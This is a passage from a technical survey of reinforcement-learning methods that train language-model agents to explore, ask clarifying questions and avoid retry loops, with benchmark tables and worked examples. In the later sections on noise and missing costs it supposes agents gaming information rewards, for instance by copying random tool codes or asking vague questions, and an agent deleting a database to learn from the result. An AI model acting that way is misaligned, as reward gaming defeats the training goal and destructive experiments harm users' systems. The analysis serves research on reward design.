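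The marks are based on simple signs. In MediQ, a question gets a good mark if it is new and the patient can answer it. In FloDial, a troubleshooting task, a question gets a good mark if the answer is "yes", a neutral one if it is "no" and a bad one if it is "unknown". The FloDial marks are crude because a "no" can rule out as many faults as a "yes". A second set of marks, for the belief updates, depends mostly on whether the agent's stated confidence moved towards the correct answer, which is in the training data.

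This table shows seven of the nine tasks on which Zou and colleagues tested the method. Each score is the average test reward as a percentage of the maximum. The reweighted versions use both sets of marks.

| Task | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, outcome only | Qwen, reweighted | Llama, untrained | Llama, outcome only | Llama, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 15.0 | 24.0 | 49.3 | 18.0 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
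| Preferences, 3 attributes per question | 10.0 | 18.3 | 80.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, all 8 attributes | 2.7 | 30.5 | 47.9 | 3.1 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Preferences, all 6 attributes | 4.2 | 32.0 | 44.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| Medical diagnosis | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 35.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 42.3 | 17.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

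Training on outcome reward alone improved the score in most cases, but for Llama it achieved almost nothing on three of the seven tasks. Reweighting did better in all 14 comparisons.

The largest gains, of 62 and 67 points, came under favourable conditions. A fixed rule produced the user's answers, so they contained no noise. The reward was all-or-nothing, which left more for step-by-step marks to add. The marks for belief updates also compared the agent's estimate with the user's true preferences, which nobody knows in real use. Qwen relied heavily on these marks and scored 32 when only its questions were marked. Llama hardly needed them, since it reached 73 without them.

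The other two tasks are versions of a telecom customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench. In the first, the agent and a simulated customer can both carry out repairs. Under ordinary training, the agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less, which solved only the problems that didn't require those tools. Reweighting raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over 70 training steps. In the second, the agent worked without a customer, and the rule marked malformed tool calls, failed tool calls and repeated actions as bad. The agent received a higher reward and made far fewer tool errors, without longer runs. This is the closest of the nine tasks to training an agent not to retry, although the rule relied on the benchmark's list of expected actions to decide what to mark as good.

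According to the theory, the marks help as long as they are right more often than wrong, weighted by how much each step matters. Marks that are 75% accurate should give half the benefit of perfect ones. When Zou and colleagues flipped marks at random on the three-attribute task, the score fell from 80 to 40 with 10% flipped, but only to 65 with 20% flipped. With half of them flipped, the marks carry no information, yet the score was 30, compared with 18 for ordinary training. Results evidently vary a lot between training runs, so the smaller gains in the table may be partly chance.

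Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* that, for agents that search for documents, the choice of intermediate signal and the choice of which steps receive its credit both affected training.

### Stopping exploration too early

Bandit problems remove some of these difficulties, because the agent gets a reward after every choice. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on bandit problems with five options. The context summarised how often the model had tried each option and the average reward from that option. Training episodes lasted 50 turns, and test episodes lasted 300.

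One version of the model learned from the rewards the options gave. Another received a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched that of UCB, the bonus rule that Schmied and colleagues told their model to follow. A third learned from written examples of UCB's calculations. The table shows results for the models with 7 billion weights. The last column counts the episodes in which the agent never chose the best option again after turn 150.

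| Agent | Average reward, 50 turns | Average reward, 300 turns | Abandoned the best option (of 64 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best average so far | 0.91 | 1.01 | 16 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3 |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Trained on the rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Trained on examples of UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6 |

On average, the trained models were about as good as the standard algorithm, but Chen and colleagues warn that they gave up on the best option more often than the untrained model did. The evidence is clearest for the model trained to imitate UCB, which gave up on the best option in 6 episodes, while the untrained model never did. The model trained on plain rewards did no worse than UCB, and a difference of three episodes in 64 could easily be chance. The untrained model's perfect record doesn't show skill,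 because it kept trying every option and earned much less.

The imitating model's written reasoning shows why it stopped exploring early. UCB's bonus for an option is *C*√(log *t* / *N*), where *t* is the number of turns so far, *N* is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and *C* is a constant. The bonus grows while the agent leaves the option untried. The model used log(*N* + 1) instead of log *t*. With *C* at 0.5, an option tried twice has a UCB bonus of 0.70 at turn 50 and 0.84 at turn 300, but in the model's version the bonus stays at 0.37. The model may therefore never return to an option that does poorly twice. Chen and colleagues suggest that training allowed this error because UCB mostly picks the option with the best average once it has tried each one a few times, so an agent can match most of UCB's choices without learning when to explore.

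The length of the training episodes probably matters too. Over 50 turns, the purely greedy rule earned exactly as much as UCB, and it fell behind only later. Training on such short episodes therefore gives an agent little incentive to explore as UCB does instead of acting greedily.

### Training over several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the horizon so that an unsuccessful attempt could still earn credit. In its method, LaMer, an agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting point. After a failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with the earlier record and the reflection in its context. Actions in the first attempt earn that attempt's reward, plus 0.6 times the second attempt's reward and 0.36 times the third's.

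Counting later attempts can change which behaviour scores higher. Suppose an agent gets a second attempt if its first fails, and success on the second is weighted by 0.6. If the agent goes straight for the goal, each attempt succeeds 40% of the time. If it explores first, the first attempt succeeds only 20% of the time, but what it learns raises the second to 90%. Counting only the first attempt, going straight for the goal scores higher, at 0.4 against 0.2. With the second attempt included, exploring scores higher, at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.63 against 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54.

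Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, MineSweeper and a simulated online shop. They compared LaMer with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that performed best among the four ordinary training algorithms they tried. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update. The table gives the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

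| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

The ordinary agent's failures were persistent, and retrying did little to remove their cause. If each attempt in the shop had an independent 73.4% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98% of the tasks, but the agent solved only 75.2%. When its first attempt failed, the second succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with about half the time for LaMer.

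On two of the three tasks, agents trained with LaMer succeeded less often on their first attempt than agents given ordinary training, so LaMer would be the worse choice for those tasks if an agent had only one chance. Training also took about twice as long, because the attempts have to run one after another. But LaMer did better than ordinary training on household tasks of types absent from training, scoring 81.0% against 58.1% on one type and 50.2% against 36.0% on another.

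The reflections were essential on Sokoban. When the context held only the record of earlier attempts, LaMer solved 34.8% of the puzzles, fewer than an agent trained the ordinary way. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%. The agent can see the whole Sokoban board from the start, so it gained by correcting its plans rather than uncovering hidden facts. MineSweeper is closer to diagnosis, since a failed attempt can reveal where the mines are.

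All of these tasks reset after a failure, but a real server may not. An agent that has learned to treat its first attempt as an experiment could therefore be dangerous where mistakes are permanent. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies a similar method to document search, where failure is harmless. It includes an option to give exploratory attempts no reward, so that only later attempts drive learning.

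### When outcome reward is enough

The training horizon has to be long enough to include the benefit of a check. It usually is in a single deployment, because reading the log helps the agent within the same run. If the information helps only in later attempts, the reward has to cover those attempts too.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this by training a Llama model with 3 billion weights and no bonus for exploring. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge, it scored 0.67 in a small grid world that stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. Its score fell to 0.25 when the world lasted three episodes, and to 0.12 when it lasted 30 but the model could read only a quarter as much of its history. Ignoring rewards from later episodes in training reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41, but made little difference in bandit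 problems. However, the training data came from random actions, so it already contained plenty of exploration, which data from a model's own attempts may not.

Training on task success reinforces checks only if the agent's belief tracking is good enough for them to noticeably improve success, and a penalty for checking means it must be better still. In the deployment example, opening the log adds 0.5*b* to the success rate, where *b* is the probability that the agent interprets the log correctly. If each check reduces the reward by 0.1, checking increases the expected reward only when *b* is above 20%. Below that level, training makes checks rarer, which leaves the agent fewer logs to learn from. A penalty that suits a competent agent may therefore prevent a less capable one from becoming competent.

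Search agents in experiments have searched both too much and too little. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), an agent trained without a penalty called its tools as much as possible, while one that lost a tenth of its reward for using any tool searched too little on questions that needed it. *SAAS* (2026) therefore penalises every search on questions the model can answer unaided, but on other questions penalises only searches beyond the number in the shortest successful run. Developers could also introduce the penalty after the agent has learned to use what it finds, though none of these studies tested that.

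The reward must also penalize any harm the agent does along the way. If it depends only on whether the new version is running, a deployment that overwrote a customer's records gets the same reward as one that left them intact, and training gives the agent no reason to check for a backup first.

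## Training with rewards for gaining information

Developers can also reward an agent for what it learns during a run, whether or not the run succeeds. The main argument for this is that rewards based on the outcome often credit the wrong searches. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) studied how an agent was trained to answer questions by searching documents. In searches up to the first document containing the answer, 38% to 51% of the text the agent wrote came from attempts that later answered wrongly, so training discouraged those searches. Redundant searches and attempts that answered correctly without finding the answer in a document made up 33% to 40% of the text that training encouraged.

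An information reward needs a definition of learning that a program can compute, and every definition leaves something out.

### Penalising repeated observations

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalise an agent for learning nothing. Their general formula subtracts a penalty γ whenever an observation fails to increase the information in the agent's memory. They measure that information by the logarithm of the number of distinct observations, so in practice the rule is simple:

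information reward = −γ if the same observation has appeared earlier in the run, and 0 otherwise

The penalty γ is 1/40 of the reward for completing the task. An agent that gets the same failure message from four deployments loses 3/40 of that reward, because the first message was new and carries no penalty.

The main test was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as finding a mug, cooling it in the fridge and putting it away. Every impossible action in ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens." The first impossible action in a run therefore goes unpenalized, but every later one incurs the penalty, even if the agent has never tried that action before. After the first failure, the agent has a reason to work out which actions are possible.

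To isolate the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for 100 updates on the same games with the same settings. Only one copy received the penalty.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in new rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations, new rooms | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Target object found, new rooms | 64.8% | 85.9% |
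| Impossible actions after the first, per run, new rooms | 10.1 | 5.1 |

Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference could be chance. After longer training, the penalised agent solved 94% of the household tasks, compared with a published 87% for GiGPO, the outcome-trained method that LaMer also used as its baseline. In a simulated online shop, it succeeded 78% of the time and GiGPO 65%. But the share of repeated actions in the shop was almost the same for both (41% and 43%), so less repetition probably explains little of that gain.

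The penalty misses repeated messages that differ only slightly. If every failed deployment prints the current time, no two messages match, and the agent can retry without penalty. The penalty also doesn't apply to an error message that is new but useless. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses near-duplicates, and say that noisy text would need a measure of similarity.

They also argue that the rule never penalises a new observation, which is true only if "new" means new text. The same text can carry different information. If a disk check and a network check both print "OK", the second rules out another possible cause, yet the agent loses γ for it. The rule would also penalise an agent for waiting while a deployment's status remains "in progress". Comparing the action and the observation together would solve the problem with the two checks, but it would also remove the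 penalty for trying one impossible action after another.

### Rewarding progress towards the right answer

A more direct approach is to measure whether an observation makes the right answer more likely. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, which introduced the method IGPO for search agents, does this at every turn. As *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it, a turn's reward is the change in the model's own probability of the true answer, and the last turn receives the usual outcome reward:

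reward for turn *t* = P(true answer | history up to *t*) − P(true answer | history up to *t* − 1)

Suppose an agent makes three searches. The first raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third raises it to 90%. The searches earn rewards of 0.3, 0 and 0.5, even if the agent then gives a wrong answer. This helps most on hard questions, where every attempt may fail. With outcome reward alone, the failed attempts would all receive the same reward, leaving GRPO with no training signal.

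The rewards add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so an agent can't collect the same gain twice. *TRACE* gives an example from a similar scoring method. An agent looking for a sports venue received a credit of 5.86 for opening a match report that named it. It then received 0.00 for searching the report for the venue's name, which confirmed what it had just read.

*TIPS* calculates rewards from the likelihood of the correct answer under a separate teacher model, using potential-based shaping. This method assigns a number to each point in a run and rewards the change in that number from one turn to the next. In the standard version, the number returns to a fixed value when the run ends, so all runs from the same starting point receive the same total bonus. The bonus can therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour receives the most reward. With a 7-billion-parameter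 Qwen model, TIPS raised the average exact-match score on seven question-answering benchmarks by 11.8% compared with PPO trained on outcomes.

#### Why lower uncertainty is not enough

Rewarding any fall in the agent's entropy requires no answer key, but it can reward the agent for becoming more certain of something false. Suppose the credential in the deployment case has expired, but an outdated log makes the agent 90% sure that the fault is transient. The agent's probability for an expired credential falls from 50% to 5%, and it assigns the remaining 5% to a wrong setting. Its entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.57 bits, so it would receive an entropy reward of 0.92 bits, even though the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true cause has fallen by 3.3 bits.

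Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, avoid this by rewarding only belief in the correct answer. Their method samples a dozen answers with the retrieved document and a dozen without it. A second model groups answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. The reward for a search is

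log P(correct group | with the document) − log P(correct group | without it)

The total reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus the average of these gains over all searches in the run multiplied by a weight λ. For a model with 3 billion weights, the average accuracy on seven benchmarks depended on λ as follows:

| λ | 0 (outcome only) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
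| Accuracy | 29.9% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |

All five positive values of λ, the weight on the information reward, gave higher accuracy than outcome reward alone, which is good evidence that this reward helped. The average gain was 2.3 points. The largest gain, 4.7 points, probably overstates the benefit, because the best weight was chosen on the same benchmarks used to report the scores. Accuracy also rises and falls irregularly with λ, which suggests a lot of random variation.

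Some documents were useful mainly in combination. One question asked where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. The band's name, Buzzcocks, was in one document, and the place where Buzzcocks formed, Bolton, was in another. Together, the two documents increased the probability of the right answer by more than the sum of their separate gains. An agent may therefore get little reward for a search that finds only the band's name, even though it needs the name to know what to search for next.

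*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to allocate training time, starting more attempts from points in a search where the right answer has become more likely.

### Rewarding feedback that changes the next action

Many tasks have no single right answer whose probability a program could track. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, instead reward an action if the feedback it produces changes what the agent does next. After a run, the training software computes the probability of each action the agent took with the preceding feedback in the context, and again with the words "No information found." in its place. If the next action consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₗ, the reward is

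(1/*l*) · Σₖ [log P(*yₖ* | history, feedback, earlier tokens) − log P(*yₖ* | history, placeholder, earlier tokens)]

The reward goes to the action that produced the feedback. Suppose the agent opens the log, reads that the credential has expired, and renews it. If the renewal is a single token with a probability of 0.8 given the log's text and 0.1 given the placeholder, the reward for opening the log is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the agent instead deploys again, and the probability of that is 0.9 with either text, the reward is zero. This matches the principle in decision theory that a test has no value if its result can't change the decision. But InfoPO does not measure whether the new decision is better than the old one.

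Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof compares the action's probability with an average over all possible feedback, whereas training uses a fixed placeholder, so in practice the equality is approximate. They also derive a minimum amount of information for success. To identify one of *M* equally likely possibilities with an error rate of at most δ, an agent must gain in total at least

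log *M* − *h*(δ) − δ log(*M* − 1)

where *h*(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For eight possible causes and a 10% error rate, this is about 2.25 bits. An agent can't succeed reliably with less, but the theorem doesn't imply that more information is always useful.

#### Balancing information and outcome

InfoPO adds the information credit to the outcome credit, with a weight that depends on how much the outcomes differ:

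total credit = outcome credit + β · *g* · information credit, with *g* = 1/(1 + e^(σ/*T*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in a group of attempts at the same task, and β and *T* are constants. If all five attempts in a group fail, σ is 0, *g* is 0.5 and the outcome credit is zero, so the agent learns only from the reward for gaining information. If two of the five succeed, σ is 0.49 and, with *T* at 0.5, *g* falls to 0.27.

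Early in training, groups with identical outcomes made up 31% to 42% of groups on two of the benchmarks and 76% to 81% on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Zou and colleagues also used. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on τ²-bench and on a task where the agent must discuss an incomplete specification with a user before writing a program. The second row gives the best result on each task among three methods without an information reward.

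| Training | Program tests passed | Telecom | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| Best without information reward | 45.7% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| InfoPO | 53.4% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 16.3% |
| InfoPO without the gate *g* | 46.6% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| InfoPO without outcome reward | 28.5% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 8.8% |

The gain in programming is large, but the gains in customer service are about one percentage point. The agent learned very little from the information reward alone, and did slightly worse than the untrained model on two of the three customer-service tasks. Performance was stable when β, the weight on the information reward, was between 0.1 and 0.5, but fell sharply at 2.0.

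### Rewarding useful questions to the user

For an agent that can ask its user, both the choice of question and the decision to ask at all matter. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a separate reward for each. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a frozen reference model, a copy whose weights do not change during training:

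gain = log P(correct answer | history with the reply) − log P(correct answer | history without the reply)

The software limits this gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward and supplied a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the correct figure. If the reply "2019" raises the reference model's probability of the correct figure from 45% to 90%, the reward for the question is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21. If the user only repeats the original request, the reward is about zero.

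This reward can improve the questions an agent asks, but it gives no signal in a run without questions. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward based on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

| | Agent asks | Agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested each part on questions about financial tables, using Qwen2.5-7B. The answer score measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

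| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and information | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus did the most to get the agent to ask questions. The information reward made those questions more useful, since answers that followed a question scored higher with the reward (0.768) than without it (0.700).

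Needless questions are still a problem. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, an agent handling 1,000 requests would ask about 140 necessary questions and 218 unnecessary ones (61% of the total). One possible reason is that a very helpful reply earns up to 0.6, twice the penalty for asking about a clear request, although the training algorithm rescales both. The problem may depend on the model, since with Gemma-2-9B and the same method, the agent asked about only 3.1% of clear requests and 81.3% of ambiguous ones.

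When the agent being trained scored its own questions, instead of a frozen reference model scoring them, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the agent asked questions on only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues attribute this to a reward that shifts as the agent changes. All these results come from single training runs. The score also fell to about 0.70 when the bonus was 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, so the method may need careful tuning.

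The choice of scoring model also matters for information self-locking, in which an agent gets no credit for collecting evidence because it can't use that evidence. InfoPO and IGPO measure information by its effect on the agent itself, so an agent that misreads every log may get no reward for opening one. A more capable separate model, such as the teacher in TIPS, could recognise a useful log before the agent learns to interpret it.

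### Training only the choice of what to investigate

In long projects, the choice of what to investigate next is a small part of the agent's output. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system in which one model reads selected evidence from earlier experiments and either writes a work order for the next investigation or ends the project. A fresh agent carries out the work order. The training method, MIRA-AC, changes only the decision-making model, whose responses made up about 26% of the combined text of decisions and investigations.

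MIRA-AC doesn't reward information directly. Each investigation earns the improvement in the best score so far:

reward for decision *t* = best score after investigation *t* − best score before it

The score comes from a quick evaluation available during the project, and a separate evaluation at the end measures success. A failed experiment gets no immediate reward. But the model learns to forecast the remaining improvement, and a decision's credit is roughly the later improvement minus that forecast. Suppose the best score is 0.40 and the model predicts a further gain of 0.15. The first experiment doesn't raise the score but rules out an explanation, which leads to a second experiment that raises the score to 0.70. The decision to run the first experiment then gets about 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 in credit.

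Samanta and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws, improving neural networks and working out which variables in a network cause which. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100, but for improving neural networks it gives the number of wins in 100 comparisons with the untrained model. Except in the last row, each figure comes from a model trained only on that kind of task.

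| Training | Formulas | Physical laws | Neural networks | Causal networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | – | 76 |
| Reward for final success only | 65 | 6 | 49 | 56 |
| Reward for progress | 60 | 10 | 58 | 48 |
| Reward for progress, one model for the first three tasks | 63 | more than 8 | 55 | 84 |

Rewarding progress did better than rewarding final success on two tasks and worse on the other two. Even the 58 wins could be luck, since a model that had learned nothing would win about 50. Training on causal networks alone made the model worse under both rewards, while training on the other three tasks made it better at causal networks. These results show that training the decisions alone can help, but they are weak evidence that rewarding progress works better than rewarding final success.

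The training seemed to change how the model investigated. A language model compared 400 pairs of runs without knowing which came from the trained model. It found that 28.0% of the trained model's runs included a test that distinguished between competing ideas, compared with 16.8% of the other runs. Only 18.8% of the trained model's runs kept trying minor variants of an unproductive idea, compared with 33.5% of the others. MIRA-AC therefore seems to have encouraged diagnosis without rewarding it directly. Samanta and colleagues caution that these labels come from one judge, and that the trained model changed direction more readily, which was sometimes worse than refining the existing solution.

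### Irrelevant information and noise

An agent may learn to collect whatever information earns the reward, even if that information does not help with the task. The duplicate penalty limits this risk because it gives no bonus for new observations, but it does not direct the agent towards useful ones. A reward based on the probability of the right answer does direct it, because irrelevant facts do not change that probability. How well this works depends on what the developer counts as the answer. If the answer includes the hour the credential expired, the agent earns a reward for finding a fact that does not affect the repair.

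InfoPO is more exposed to noise, since it rewards any feedback that influences the next action. Suppose a tool returns a random six-digit code and the agent copies it into its next command. The code is almost certain with the feedback and nearly impossible to guess without it, so the call earns a large reward even if the command is useless. The agent could do this repeatedly, because each code is new. None of the InfoPO experiments tested this kind of noise.

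Kong and colleagues checked whether high rewards went to sensible actions. On τ²-bench, good actions earned an average of 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017. But they counted any valid tool call as good if the agent had not misused or repeated it, so a valid but irrelevant call could qualify. The comparison shows that the reward distinguishes working actions from broken or repeated ones, which is useful against retry loops, but it is weaker evidence that the reward favors relevant actions.

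They also tested whether agents would ask vague questions to draw out long replies. With the gate, of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% asked for a specific detail, such as an order number, and 12.4% asked a general question, such as "Could you tell me more?" Without the gate, the shares were 32.3% and 31.2%, and the average conversation grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns. The gate therefore seems effective against this form of over-asking. It gives more weight to the outcome when attempts differ in success, so it helps less on tasks where every attempt fails.

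A reward that adds up to the difference between final and initial belief also keeps the agent from gaining by first confusing itself and then clearing up the confusion. CIGAsk's limits weaken this protection in principle, because the agent loses at most 0.5 before weighting for a misleading reply but can earn up to 2.0 for a reply that corrects it.

### When nobody knows the answer

IGPO, CIGAsk and the method of Hu and colleagues need the correct answer during training, though not afterwards. On question-answering tasks this adds no new requirement, because the outcome reward already uses the answer. The requirement is harder to meet in software repair, where a developer can check whether the server works without knowing why it failed. Developers could deliberately break a test system so that they know the cause of each fault, but the agent would then learn only from faults they had thought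 of. Zhang names a related limitation, that IGPO needs a reliable estimate of the chance of success after every turn.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need the correct answer. It scores possible answers by how well the evidence supports them, and rewards a turn for moving the agent towards the better-supported ones. This guards against unsupported certainty, but the best-supported answer can still be wrong if the available evidence is misleading. CIGAsk also needs a label for every ambiguous request. Its developers suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers differ, but they have not tested this.

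InfoPO and the duplicate penalty don't need answers or labels, but InfoPO takes more computing power because it evaluates each action again with the feedback hidden. This made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

### Costs missing from the reward

None of these rewards accounts for the time or other resources an action takes. Reading a log for half a minute and repeating a ten-minute deployment earn the same information reward if both would identify the fault. Some of the methods limit extra actions indirectly. Hu and colleagues average the gains over all searches in a run, so a search that reveals less than the average lowers the total reward. CIGAsk penalises asking about clear requests, but the penalty is the same whether the user can answer in a second or has to look something up. MIRA-AC has a fixed limit on the number of investigations, so each one leaves fewer for later.

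A developer could subtract the time each action takes from its information reward, as CuriosiTree subtracts a price when it chooses a medical test. The developer would have to decide how many minutes a bit of information is worth, because there is no fixed conversion. The penalty could also stop a weak agent from learning to check, as penalties in outcome training can.

Leaving an experiment's downsides out of the reward matters most when the experiment can do damage. An agent could learn whether a service needs a database by deleting the database and seeing whether the service fails. InfoPO would reward the deletion because the result would be highly informative and would change the agent's next action. The agents in these studies worked on simulated tasks, where they could do no lasting damage.

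### New tasks and larger models

All five approaches have had some success outside their training tasks:

| Method | Size of trained models (billion weights) | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate penalty | 1.5 | 94.5% success in new rooms, compared with 82.8% for GiGPO |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 and 7 | The 3-billion model averaged 32.5% on five new benchmarks, compared with 27.5% with outcome reward only |
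| InfoPO | 1.5 to 7 | Better than methods without information reward on three new kinds of conversation |
| CIGAsk | 3 to 9 | Accuracy unchanged or slightly higher on two new sets of trivia and search questions |
| MIRA-AC | 27 | 84 causal networks solved, compared with 76 before training |

Most of these tasks resemble the ones in training. New rooms in ALFWorld follow the same rules and produce the same failure message, and the five new benchmarks also consist of factual questions. MIRA-AC moved furthest between subjects, but the model had already learned to forecast progress on causal networks before its decision training. CIGAsk asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the new questions. This suggests that it had not learned to ask about everything, but the new questions have no ambiguity labels, so nobody can tell how often it failed to ask when it needed to.

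Agents also need to cope with users who differ from those in training. When GPT-4.1 replaced the smaller model that had simulated the user, InfoPO's average score on τ²-bench rose from 0.173 to 0.215, so the agent did not depend on the original user model. CIGAsk was more sensitive to the choice of user model during training, and its answer score fell to 0.677 when a weak model simulated the user. In a check of eight cases, that model's reply matched the user's intended meaning only once.

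The benefit may shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues found that the information reward improved answers after a question more for a model with 3 billion weights than for one with 7 billion. Dupty and colleagues expect larger models to loop less even without their penalty, which fits the low loop rates of the strongest models on text puzzles. A duplicate penalty would miss an agent that repairs the wrong problem in a different way each time. A reward tied to the true cause might catch this, but researchers have tested such rewards mainly on question answering. *A²TGPO*, for example, leaves longer tasks and a wider range of tools to future work.

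## Retry limits, loop detectors and other changes to the surrounding software

In some agents, the harness repeats a step until it succeeds, without any decision by the model. Training can make a model less likely to retry, but it can't fix this kind of loop, so developers have to fix it in the code. They can also use the harness to limit or redirect a model that repeats itself.

### Loops written into the code

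In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could run without limit. Their scanner reads a project's code without running it. It lists the loops, model calls, tool calls and limits, then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others. Many cycles in this graph don't look like loops in the code, because developers using a framework such as LangGraph can declare that one step follows another and leave the repeating to the framework. The scanner picks out cycles that include an expensive step, such as a model call, or that keep adding to the context. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce the output that triggers it.

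The scanner found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the scanner had failed to recognise. Of the 68, 17 were unlimited retries, 16 were unlimited tool calls and 14 were unlimited conversations between agents. Reviewers confirmed a finding only if no effective limit covered the loop, so all 68 lacked one by definition.

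Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers found seven more when they searched some of the projects again with Codex and with GPT-5.5 alone. The reviewers judged the code by reading it, so the count shows how many loops could run forever, not how often they do.

One of the confirmed loops is in a project called LiteRAG, where the model has to write a plan in a format that the program can parse. In simplified form, the code does the following:

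1. Ask the model for a plan.
2. Try to parse the answer. If this fails, discard the error and go back to step 1.
3. Check the plan. If it is unacceptable, go back to step 1.

Suppose a program calls a model again whenever it can't parse the answer, and 90% of answers parse, independently of each other. The program then makes 1.1 calls per request on average, and five failures in a row happen once in 100,000 requests. A developer testing the program would probably never notice a problem. But if one user's request always leads to an answer that doesn't parse, the program calls the model forever. A limit of five attempts would end that loop and hardly ever affect ordinary requests. The model's judgement can't end it, because the code discards the parsing error and nothing in the model's input shows that earlier answers failed.

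Sample code from NVIDIA for a virtual assistant has a similar loop, but it changes the prompt after a failure. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. The loop has no retry limit either, and each attempt makes the context longer.

### Loops that need both a model error and a harness error

Other loops start when the model makes a mistake and the harness handles it badly. In their study of bug reports, Chen and colleagues call such problems agent-reactive bugs, and found 255 of them in four products. In 33, the symptom was a retry loop, as with the Gemini-CLI agent described earlier, which kept rereading a file and retrying the same failed edit.

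| Product | Type | Agent-reactive bugs | Retry loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-CLI | Coding agent | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Codex | Coding agent | 82 | 11 (13%) |
| LangChain | Framework for building agents | 47 | 3 (6%) |
| CrewAI | Framework for building agents | 36 | 1 (3%) |

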